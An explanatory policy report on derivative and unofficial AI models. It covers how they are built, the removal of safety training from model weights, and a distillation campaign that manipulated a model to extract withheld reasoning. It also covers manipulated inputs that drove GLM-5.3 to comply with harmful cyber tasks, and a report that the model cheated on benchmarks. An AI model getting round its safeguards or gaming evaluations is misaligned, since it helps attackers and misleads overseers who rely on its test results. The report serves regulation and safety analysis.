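# Regulating derivative and unofficial AI models: registration, provenance and tracing who built on a base model

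## What are derivative and unofficial AI models?

A derivative AI model is made from an existing one, called the base model, by training it further, blending it with another, shrinking it, or training a new model on its answers. An unofficial model is a derivative or plain copy that someone runs or distributes outside the original developer's services and without the developer's supervision. Unofficial models can be legal, and the developer's licence often permits people to make them. Derivative and unofficial models matter to regulators because new AI rules fall mainly on the companies that train large models, and someone further down the line can undo the safety work those rules require, as *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains.

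### Weights and open-weight releases

A trained language model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's software adjusts the weights over a trillion or more words and word fragments until the model predicts text well. The weights then hold everything the model has learned. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own hardware, copy it or alter it. Everyone else has to send requests to someone who has it, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program query another.

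In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes this from open source in the stricter sense, where the developer also releases the training data and code so that others can replicate the model. Few developers go that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Outsiders may therefore know little about how a base model was made, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* also notes, and anyone who builds on the model inherits that gap in knowledge.

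### Ways of building on a model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, typically on a much smaller dataset, to suit it to a use such as medicine or legal drafting. It usually costs less than 1% as much as the original training, according to Williams and colleagues, who cite Davidson and others. But there is no upper limit. The coding-software company Cursor used about three times as much computing to train one derivative as had gone into its base model, judging by the shares given in VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Fine-tuning normally requires access to the weights, but some developers of closed models offer it as a service and keep the weights on their own machines.

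An adapter leaves the base as it is and adds a small file of corrections. In LoRA, a widely used method that *Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds* (2025) sets out, the correction to a $d \times d$ table of weights is the product of two thin tables, $A$ (of size $d \times r$) and $B$ (of size $r \times d$), and the modifier trains only those two. With $d = 4096$ and $r = 8$, say, that makes 65,536 numbers to train in place of about 16.8 million, or 0.4%. The modifier can publish the adapter alone, in which case users must fetch the base separately. Or the modifier can fold it in:

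$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_{\text{base}} + AB$$

The result is the same size as the base, and the adapter no longer exists as a separate file.

Compression mostly means quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a trillion-weight model from about two terabytes to half a terabyte, with some loss of precision. People also combine quantization with adapter training. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes some methods that train an adapter alongside a base model already quantized to 4 bits, and others that add the adapter to the base weights first and then quantize the result.

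Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by taking a weighted average. According to *Model Merging* (2026), people can do this on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor, and may need only the skill to choose the mixing proportions. Roughly 30% of the models on one public leaderboard were merges at the time of writing. A merged model has at least two parents, which may have different makers and licences.

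Distillation doesn't require access to the original model's weights. The modifier sends a model large numbers of questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to give similar ones. AI companies routinely do this to their own models to get smaller and cheaper versions, but they object when competitors do it to them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models in breach of its terms. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes operators who manipulated their interactions with the model to extract reasoning that OpenAI withholds from users, without breaking encryption or compromising a database. In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, three US security agencies,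 the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), describe shorter development times and lower spending.

Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and write software around the model, such as a program that lets it search the web or work through a long task in steps. Engineers call this scaffolding. It doesn't produce a derivative model, but it can change what the model can do. Williams and colleagues cite work on enhancements that include scaffolding, prompting and fine-tuning. Most of these enhancements improved benchmark results more than training with five times as much compute would have.

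| Method | What it needs | Rough cost | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Weights, or the developer's fine-tuning service | Typically under 1% of original training; sometimes far more | Altered weights that still resemble the base; service logs if the developer hosts it |
| Adapter | Weights | Less than full fine-tuning, because the base stays frozen | A small file that works only with its base, until someone folds it in |
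| Compression | Weights | Low; simple methods need no further training | The same model in a smaller file, with rounded numbers |
| Merging | Weights of two or more models | A consumer computer | A blend of the parents' weights |
| Distillation | Outputs only | Many queries plus a training run; less than starting afresh | Query logs with the original developer; no shared weights |
| Wrapping in software | Weights or API access | Ordinary programming | None in the weights; API logs if the model runs on the developer's service |

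Unlike these traces, which are by-products, labels are deliberate records. The main place for them is Hugging Face, the best-known hosting platform for model weights. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes a "base_model" field where an uploader can name a model's parent or parents, with four possible relations: fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized version. Distillation is not on the list. The label is also optional, since Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* tells uploaders that they can publish without a model card.

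### Four kinds of unofficial model

Some unofficial models are licensed derivatives that a company runs privately, such as Composer 2, a programming model that Cursor launched in March 2026. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the team chose Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 (1.04 trillion parameters) as the base after internal evaluations, trained it further on code-heavy text, and then used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on coding tasks. Cursor had a valid licence through Fireworks, a company that hosts models, but did not mention Kimi at launch, an omission that one of its founders later called "a miss". According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the public learned of the model's origin only after Kimi employees investigated it. VentureBeat instead credits an outside developer, who noticed the model's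 identifier in Cursor's API traffic. If so, the discovery depended on a label that Cursor could have changed.

Leaked weights lead to unlicensed, unofficial models. Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023 and granted access case by case, for non-commercial research, to academics, public bodies, civil-society groups and industry laboratories. About a week after requests opened, on 3 March according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, someone posted a torrent on the forum 4chan that let users download the weights from one another without a central server. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described it as the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak and appeared to be filing takedown requests; a copy on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline. But takedown requests can't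 remove copies from home computers, and 4chan members already claimed to be running LLaMA at home. Anyone who fine-tuned a leaked copy made a derivative that Meta had never licensed. The leak now looks almost like an ordinary release in Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models, which opens with LLaMA. That entry links to a copy under an account named "huggyllama", whereas the next entry, Llama 2, links to Meta's own account.

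A safeguard-stripped model is a derivative from which somebody has removed the training to refuse harmful requests. Sellers and hobbyists often label these models "uncensored" or "abliterated". Williams and colleagues cite a research example, BadLlama, which was made from Meta's Llama 2-Chat. They conclude from this and similar work that modifiers can undo safety training at relatively low cost while the model keeps most of its abilities. They also cite a finding that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken safeguards by accident, so some models with damaged safeguards will carry no such label, and their makers may not know about the damage. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that in July 2026 removable guardrails were one of the worries about open models in the American argument over a possible ban.

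Some resold services also hide which model they use. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models, evade the developers' regional restrictions and do not document where their answers come from. Individuals who did not clearly disclose their identity ran 15 of them. The researchers tested 24 endpoints (one model as sold by one service) from three of these services by comparing their answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed the identity check. Two of the services sold a model as OpenAI's GPT-5, but its answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

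This kind of matching is probabilistic, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as evidence of substitution, not proof. It can also miss other kinds of degradation. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash passed the identity check at all three services, but its accuracy on a medical exam benchmark fell from about 84% on the official service to about 37%. The researchers guess that the sellers ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or reduced to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) observes that cost is also the obvious motive for outright substitution. Customers without access to the weights or servers would struggle to detect it.

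### What the developer controls on an official platform

On an official platform, the developer runs the model itself. Each user has an account, and the developer can log each request and close the account. This let Anthropic count the 16 million exchanges and trace them to approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The developer can also change the service during a campaign. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

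None of this applies to a downloaded model. A person running weights on their own machine needs no account, sends the developer no requests, and can keep using the model even if the developer disapproves. After the LLaMA leak, Meta could do little more than ask other companies to delete their copies.

The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because an account doesn't establish who is using it. The 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each, and many of those accounts may have looked like ordinary customers. The US agencies describe a gray market of proxies, called "transfer stations", that pass requests along and make them harder to trace. When a shadow API does serve the genuine model, the developer can use its logs to trace requests to the reseller's account, but not to the reseller's customers. A developer can reliably cut off an account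 on its official platform, but finding out who is behind it takes more work.

### Original developer, modifier and operator

Three roles come up often in discussions of responsibility. The original developer trained the base model. A modifier changes a model that someone else made. An operator runs a model, whether or not they changed it. One company can hold two of these roles, as Cursor does with Composer 2, but the roles can also be held by parties with no connection to each other.

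In a hypothetical case, a company in South Korea trains a model and publishes the weights. A researcher in Brazil fine-tunes it on medical texts. A hobbyist in Poland merges the Brazilian version with a model that writes more fluently, and a programmer in Kenya compresses the merged model to fit on an office computer. A clinic in Canada downloads the compressed file and uses it to answer patients' questions. The Korean company is the original developer, the researcher, hobbyist and programmer are modifiers, and the clinic is the operator. Each is in a different legal system. Only the licence terms that came with each download connect them, and the clinic may know its supplier only as a user name. If the hobbyist left the base-model field blank, even with no intent to hide anything, the record linking the clinic's model to the Korean original is incomplete.

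These roles are not sharply defined. Williams and colleagues call the modifier a "downstream developer", but note that the term has no generally accepted definition. Their own definition includes people who only add scaffolding, whom a law would leave out if it defined modification as changing the weights. "Original developer" can also be a relative term. Moonshot is the original developer to Cursor because it trained Kimi K2.5, but Anthropic accuses Moonshot, among other companies, of distilling Claude. The accusation does not establish that Claude's answers went into K2.5, but if they did, Composer 2 descends partly from Claude without sharing any of its weights.

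### Registration, provenance and attribution

Proposals for regulating these models often conflate registration, provenance and tracing, which serve different purposes. Registration is a duty to enter a model or its maker in an official record. It requires no approval, unlike licensing, under which a developer must get official permission before building or releasing a model. Licensing in this sense is separate from the copyright licence that accompanies published weights. A regulator would consult a register to learn who has declared which model.

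Provenance is the history of how a model was made, by whom and from what. Evidence for it comes from labels and documents, or from provenance tests, which check statistically whether one model descends from another. Attribution means establishing which model, and which person or organisation, was behind an event such as a fraud or a cyberattack.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. Nobody seriously doubted that the weights in the 4chan torrent were Meta's, but knowing this didn't help anyone find the people who ran them. Zhang and colleagues could match some endpoints to a likely model, but most of the sellers stayed anonymous. In the invented chain, a Canadian investigator could read the Korean company's complete register entry and learn nothing about the file from Kenya. Conversely, police who seize a fraudster's laptop with a model on it have found the culprit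 but may still not know whose model it was.

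## What harm have modified models done?

Researchers have counted thousands of models stripped of their safeguards and shown how readily they help with harmful tasks, but have rarely traced a particular injury to a modified model. In 2025 Williams and colleagues called verifiable examples of modifiers causing concrete harm "surprisingly scarce". They suggested that this might be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the damage. They added that press coverage tends to focus on the misuse of an AI system and ignore the underlying model and whether anyone had altered it. The scarcity could therefore mean that modified models do little harm, or that the harm they do has not been traced to them.

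Most of the numbers cited in this debate come from website searches, which can show only that a dangerous-sounding model exists. Showing what the model can do requires controlled tests. To show that it hurt someone, an investigator has to find a victim and establish which model the culprit used.

### Counting safeguard-stripped models

Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as stripped of safeguards. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives a larger total for an earlier date, because the researchers looked beyond tags. They searched Hugging Face for telltale words in several languages, went through the accounts of known makers, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. They counted 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 compressed copies for January 2024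 to early March 2026. These are counts of uploads, so the same weights can appear many times. No human checked the sorting, and 10a Labs did not measure how often GPT-5 got it wrong.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, counted 11,598 uncensored models by a different method. They started with 1,218 models known to be uncensored, linked 17,104 models to one another and to their training datasets, and inferred the status of the rest from these links. They then tested 84 of the flagged models, chosen at random, and all 84 were uncensored. But their definition covers any model that lacks proper safeguards, including base models that never had any. The most downloaded model on their list, with over 19 million downloads, is an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral, so that figure is little evidence of demand for models whose safeguards have been removed.

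The supply of stripped models is growing quickly. By 10a Labs' count, makers published about 89 original stripped models a month until November 2025. Then a new tool automated the work, and the rate was about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. Most makers (61%) published only one model. About 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion weights, which is small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card. 10a Labs stopped collecting before the most capable open-weight models of 2026 came out. An "uncensored" label doesn't guarantee that a model will comply with every unsafe request. In an earlier survey by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, uncensored models complied with 74.1% of such requests.

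There is less evidence about what people build with these models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend a stripped model. GPT-5 classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful ends. General-purpose chatbots made up 37% of the total, and nine applications were dedicated malware generators. The applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) in total, or roughly seven each, which suggests that many have few users. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings related to uncensored models. Advertisements and menacing program descriptions show intent but don't establish that anyone was attacked.

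### Cyberattacks

The best evidence on capability concerns GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) announced on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. According to Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026), the team ran the tests in isolated environments, against targets created only for the tests.

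| Test | Version of GLM-5.3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write a complete exploit (working attack code) for a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page code | As released | 50 of 410 attempts (12%); Mythos Preview managed 56 (14%) |
| Take full control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | As released | 4%; Mythos Preview 6% |
| Go along with harmful tasks in a simulated world, 50 trials per variant | As released, with manipulated text input | 64% with one technique, 92% with another |
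| The same | Refusals removed from the weights | 100% |
| Refuse clearly harmful requests | Refusals removed from the weights | 2–12% refused, down from over 90% |

Stokel-Walker quotes the 12% figure in an article about stripped models, so readers could easily take it to describe one, but the researchers measured it on the base model, GLM-5.3 as Z.ai released it. The 100% figure describes a derivative, but it measures willingness, and a model that agrees to every request may still fail at most of them. It's reasonable to suppose that the stripped version kept its hacking ability, since Fasano and colleagues saw no drop in its performance on science questions, but those questions are only an indirect test of whether it can write exploits.

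In a test closer to real use, one of the researchers had GLM-5.3 spend a day looking for flaws in a popular browser, which took less than an hour of the researcher's own time. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

As Vonk points out, Anthropic has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai. But other testers broadly agree that the model is capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but placed it about four months behind the best American models. CAISI gave it 61.1% on the V8 benchmark, against 100% for the best American score. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is far above Anthropic's 12% because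 CAISI took the best of three tries at each task and awarded partial credit, whereas Anthropic counted complete exploits per attempt. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw the model succeed at multistage attacks. The model's cheating is a reason to treat any single benchmark score with some care.

Criminals can also buy access to a model that someone else runs. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, a subscription service that promised answers "without moral or ethical restrictions". The security company Sophos spotted an advertisement for it on a hacking forum on 24 August 2026. The forum post quoted $35 to $75 a month, but the service's own website quoted $22 to about $47. The seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion weights. Sophos could not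 verify this and thought, with low confidence, that the service was built on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Sophos researchers asked the cheapest tier for a simple remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer, and received source code with an explanation in Russian. They did not run the code or check that it worked, and Sophos obtained no proof of a crime.

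Luciferus is on sale and will answer a request for malware, but it is unclear whether it is a derivative model. Sophos notes that many services of this kind are probably built on fine-tuned open models, but others may just be special instructions or software wrapped around an existing model. Markovic does not mention any customers or victims.

Stokel-Walker writes that the dangers of stripped models "aren't hypothetical", but the evidence he offers is Anthropic's laboratory result. By 6 October 2026, more than a month after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports in *GLM-5.3* (2026) that Nathan Lambert made this point and thinks it weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does carry some weight, given how strong the warnings were. But a month is a short time, and people who run the weights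 on their own machines leave no logs with Z.ai, so an attack made with GLM-5.3 could easily have looked like any other.

In November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which users had downloaded 2,428 times, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). The largest campaign attacked people who downloaded two supposedly "uncensored" models by hiding a Windows trojan in the files. Software that runs models ignores the part of the file that held the trojan, so downloading it did not necessarily cause an infection. The danger came from ordinary malware with an attractive label, and would have been the same if the model had refused every harmful request.

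### Sexual images and role-play

In cases involving sexual images, the victims are usually known but the model that made the images isn't. Williams and colleagues cite news coverage of hundreds of British celebrities targeted in deepfake pornography. The researchers could not say whether the perpetrators had used modified models, but thought it plausible in at least some cases.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 image generators that had each been adapted to depict a particular real person, mostly on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded them just under 15 million times since November 2022. The study analysed over 2,000 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two families of open-weight image generators, and 96% of them targeted women. The subjects ranged from celebrities to Instagram users without large followings.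 Descriptions and other metadata showed that many of the makers intended the models for sexual content, although the hosting sites' terms ostensibly prohibit it.

These figures don't measure how many images people made. The downloads average about 430 per model, and a person could use one download to make thousands of pictures or none. Some users presumably wanted to show a celebrity in a harmless scene. But Hawkins and colleagues believe they found only a fraction of the models that exist, and they could not have seen those that people kept private.

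The link between the modification and the harm is still tighter for sexual images of real people than for hacking. An image generator that hasn't been trained on pictures of a private individual can't produce her likeness from her name, but fine-tuning it on her photographs makes this possible. A model adapted to produce sexual images of a particular woman without her consent has no obvious legitimate use, so it's hard to argue that its maker was only offering a general tool.

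More recent reports suggest that the problem has spread beyond Civitai and doesn't depend entirely on modified models. In June 2026 the publication Transformer reported that Hugging Face hosted "nudification" tools aimed at a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet and other senior American politicians. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites an NBC News report that Apple threatened to remove an official service, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes.

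Text models can also produce abusive material. Lin and colleagues found that 52 of the 188 web applications they examined ran on uncensored models. One of the services reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. Erotic role-play was among the most common uses of uncensored models, and the researchers report that some of it involved the sexual abuse of children. Such output is itself abuse, so the harm doesn't depend on a later crime. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which Williams and colleagues cite, contains an offence aimed at models optimised to make child sexual abuse material. Under Lin and colleagues' broad definition, however, an application may run on a model that never had safeguards to remove.

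### How much does a derivative add?

A derivative model adds danger only to the extent that it lets people do things they couldn't have done, or wouldn't have bothered to do, without it. By that measure, removing GLM-5.3's refusals added little. Fasano and colleagues got the original model to comply with harmful tasks in 92% of trials without changing the weights, and removing the refusals raised compliance by another eight percentage points. When CAISI (2026) tested the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, in July, its built-in safeguards already allowed it to help develop exploits. Someone with a little skill and the original weights could therefore do most of what a stripped version allows. On this evidence, Z.ai's decision to publish the weights mattered more than any later modification.

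The difference between open and closed models was much larger. Fasano and colleagues report that none of the same attacks succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on, and Claude's customers can't use two of the three techniques. Closed models are also more capable, so an attacker who manages to misuse one gets a better tool. But the gap has narrowed. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. An attacker who can't misuse a closed model would therefore wait a few months for an open model with similar cyber capabilities.

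The figures for GLM-5.3, however, come from experts, who least need a ready-made derivative. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he distinguished this from offering stripped models to everyone. Data from 10a Labs give this distinction some support. The number of new applications built on stripped models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise accelerated in mid-2025, before the surge in stripped models themselves and at about the time one distribution service made them easy to install. This timing suggests that convenience matters more than the number of models available, but it is not conclusive, since applications built on ordinary models were presumably increasing too.

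The most capable models are harder to run. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, whether or not its safeguards have been removed. The thousands of small models in 10a Labs' count are easy to run, but nobody has shown that they can do what GLM-5.3 did to a browser. The two findings together therefore do not show that thousands of models capable of expert-level hacking are available to download.

People who make and use stripped models say they have good reasons. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it only turns a model into "an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports his claim that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Nobody seems to have measured this, and 10a Labs' finding that 75% of applications were ambiguous neither confirms nor refutes it. The claims about defensive use are easier to believe, because security staff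 need to write and study attack code to find weaknesses in their own systems, and a model that refuses to discuss exploits is not much use to them. Woodward worries about how freely unrestricted models circulate, but accepts that they are effective for this work.

To find vulnerabilities, defenders don't necessarily need public models stripped of their safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and Fasano and colleagues report that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This arrangement keeps a capable model away from most attackers, but it also excludes small firms and independent researchers that the company doesn't select, for whom an open model may be the only realistic choice.

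Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits of stripped models outweigh the risks, Stokel-Walker reports. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped to explain how refusals work inside a model, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for ways of customising models that fall between full developer control and removing nearly every restriction. A penetration tester could then have a model that discusses exploits but still refuses to help with, say, a biological weapon. Anyone with the weights could still strip the remaining refusals, but fewer people would have a legitimate reason to.

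## What do published records say about where a model came from?

Most models on Hugging Face have no usable record of the model their maker started from, and when an uploader does name a base model, Hugging Face doesn't verify it. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 2,751,212 models in March 2026 and 3,192,960 in late October. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorDex*, examined every entry in March and found base-model information for only 25.8% of them, or about 710,000. They were studying storage rather than regulation, since a platform that knows a fine-tuned model's base can save a lot of disk space by storing only the differences between the two.

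Popular models have better records, but 54.3% of the top fifth by downloads still had no base-model information. Below the 40th percentile, the figure was consistently above 88%. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier count by Horwitz and others, which found no documented parent for more than 60% of models. The two results come from different snapshots and possibly different definitions, so they don't prove that record-keeping has got worse.

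A model trained from scratch has no parent to name, so a blank base-model field doesn't always mean that information is missing. Lan and colleagues classify 99.6% of the models on the site as fine-tuned, which would mean that nearly every blank field should name a parent. That figure seems high, since it would mean that barely one model in 250 was trained from scratch, and they can't have derived it from the base-model field alone.

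Counts for a single family also vary. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 Hugging Face report of 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026) puts the total above 170,000 by the end of November, which is consistent with that rate. But Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face counts only what is on its own site, which may explain some of the difference. Neither Hugging Face's count nor Alibaba's can include derivatives that people keep private and never mention.

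### How the family tree works and where it breaks

If an uploader fills in the "base_model" field but doesn't specify how the new model relates to its parent, Hugging Face infers the relationship. Many software libraries add some metadata automatically during an upload, so a blank field may be due more to the uploader's tools than to any wish to hide the parent model.

Each completed field links a child to a parent, and the links form a family tree. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the metadata of 1.86 million models and drew these trees. One of them starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models. Granite's 18 direct children are five fine-tunes and 13 quantized versions. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have children of their own, but the tree reaches five generations.

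If the maker of one of those two fine-tunes had left the field blank, every model below it would have dropped out of IBM's tree. The fine-tune would look like a base model with a family of its own, even if all its descendants had filled in their fields correctly. Long chains are therefore fragile. If each maker names the parent with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a chain of $n$ links is complete is

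$$P(\text{complete}) = p^n$$

If each link independently has a 90% chance of being recorded, a four-link chain is complete about 66% of the time and a ten-link chain about 35%. Laufer and colleagues found lineages nearly 40 generations deep, but they could see only chains with no missing links.

A completed field can also be wrong. Lan and colleagues note that users often copy metadata from other repositories or edit it in ways that misstate a model's lineage. The field also takes Hugging Face model identifiers, so it doesn't suit a base model from elsewhere.

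Repackagers are groups that convert or compress other people's models so that they run more easily. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models. Someone who fine-tunes a repackaged copy may name the repackager's version as the parent, and a reader then needs the repackager's own record to trace the model to its original developer.

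Researchers can fill some gaps using the configuration file that usually comes with a model, which may name the model that training started from. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) treats these names only as candidates, because people sometimes type them in by hand and software sometimes exports a reference that makes sense only on the system of the person who modified the model.

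The text of a model card can also help identify a model's parent. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 cases in which the true parent was known but the structured field had been removed. A method that used only the network of links among models scored 0.549, on a scale where 1 means the true parent always came first in the list of guesses. Searching the card text for parent names before using the network raised the score to 0.831. This works when the modifier named the parent in the text, so it mostly recovers the ancestry of models whose makers weren't hiding it.

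Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to record details that a model's metadata often misses, including which model it derived from. They started with download records for 851,000 models, each with at least 200 downloads, which together made up 97.6% of all downloads on the site. The annotators covered the most popular models of each week, 2,875 in all, which accounted for almost half of all downloads. Careful manual work can therefore cover much of what people ordinarily use. It helps less with a dangerous model that only a few people download, since the study left out the million or so models with fewer than 200 downloads, and Lan and colleagues found the worst records among unpopular models.

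### What gets lost between parent and child

Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Two fine-tunes of the same parent also resemble each other in their metadata more than either resembles the parent. Someone guessing a model's parent by comparing cards could therefore easily pick a sibling instead.

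Base models have also become less well documented. Longpre and colleagues report that in 2022 about 79% of downloads were of models whose developers disclosed training data that others could obtain. By 2025 this had fallen to about 39%. Over the same period, models with no documented licence rose from 17% to 31% of downloads.

Some licences help show which model a derivative came from because they must be passed on with it. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for instance, requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it restricts some uses, including sexually explicit content. Someone who republishes a Gemma derivative under the MIT licence, which has no such terms, removes both the restrictions and a clue to the model's origin.

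Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 parent-child pairs of models and found that the child's licence differed from the parent's in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000 pairs. Most changes were from restrictive licences to looser ones, and Gemma's licence was most often replaced by Apache 2.0 or MIT. Some of these changes may have been allowed, since some licences let a modifier choose new terms, but a modifier can't normally cancel a restriction that someone else imposed. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the preference for openness is stronger than the fear of enforcement.

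More licence terms disappear when programmers build models into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) audited 1.6 million models, 364,000 datasets and 140,000 GitHub projects in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developer dropped restrictive clauses by adopting a permissive licence. The researchers also built a prototype that checks almost 200 kinds of clause and can resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. Such a tool depends on records of which model an application uses and which licence really applies to that model, so gaps in those records limit what it can check.

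### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor launched Composer 2 without naming Kimi K2.5 as its base. The commercial product never appeared on a hosting platform, so Cursor had no base-model field to fill in. Cursor had a commercial reason to want its own model because, as The Decoder points out, it competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, against 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and cost much less.

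Fynn, an outside developer, spotted the Kimi identifier in Cursor's API traffic and posted the finding on X, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) also credits users with the discovery and says they then pressed Cursor for an explanation. The investigation by Kimi employees may have been in addition to the users' work.

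Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 20 March. It said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" and confirmed that the arrangement through Fireworks was authorised. So the companies presumably had contracts documenting it, but the public couldn't see them. Cursor promised to be clearer about provenance in future announcements. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* names K2.5 as the base of the next version, Composer 2.5, too.

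Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, played down the base model's share of the work. eWeek reports him saying that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training, which is the three-to-one ratio mentioned in the first section. The Decoder instead reports that the base accounted for a quarter of the pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. If so, Cursor used three times as much computing on further pretraining as went into the base, and then more on reinforcement learning, so the base's share of the total would be below a quarter.

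Outsiders can't check either version without Cursor's training records, and Cursor had an interest in reporting a low figure for K2.5's share of the computing. Even if that share was a quarter, it doesn't follow that K2.5 contributed only a quarter of the model's ability. Cursor's training built on what K2.5 had already learned about language and code, and might have achieved far less without it.

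Other disputes have depended on outsiders noticing a problem. Bin Adil and Aamir mention Llama3-V, which turned out in June 2024 to be largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In the cases they describe, the investigation happened because someone with the right skills had the time to do it.

### File hashes

A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice two different files never share one. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 64 characters, whatever the size of the file. The hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the first letter changes a single bit of the text, but the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, and nobody could tell from the two hashes that the words are almost the same.

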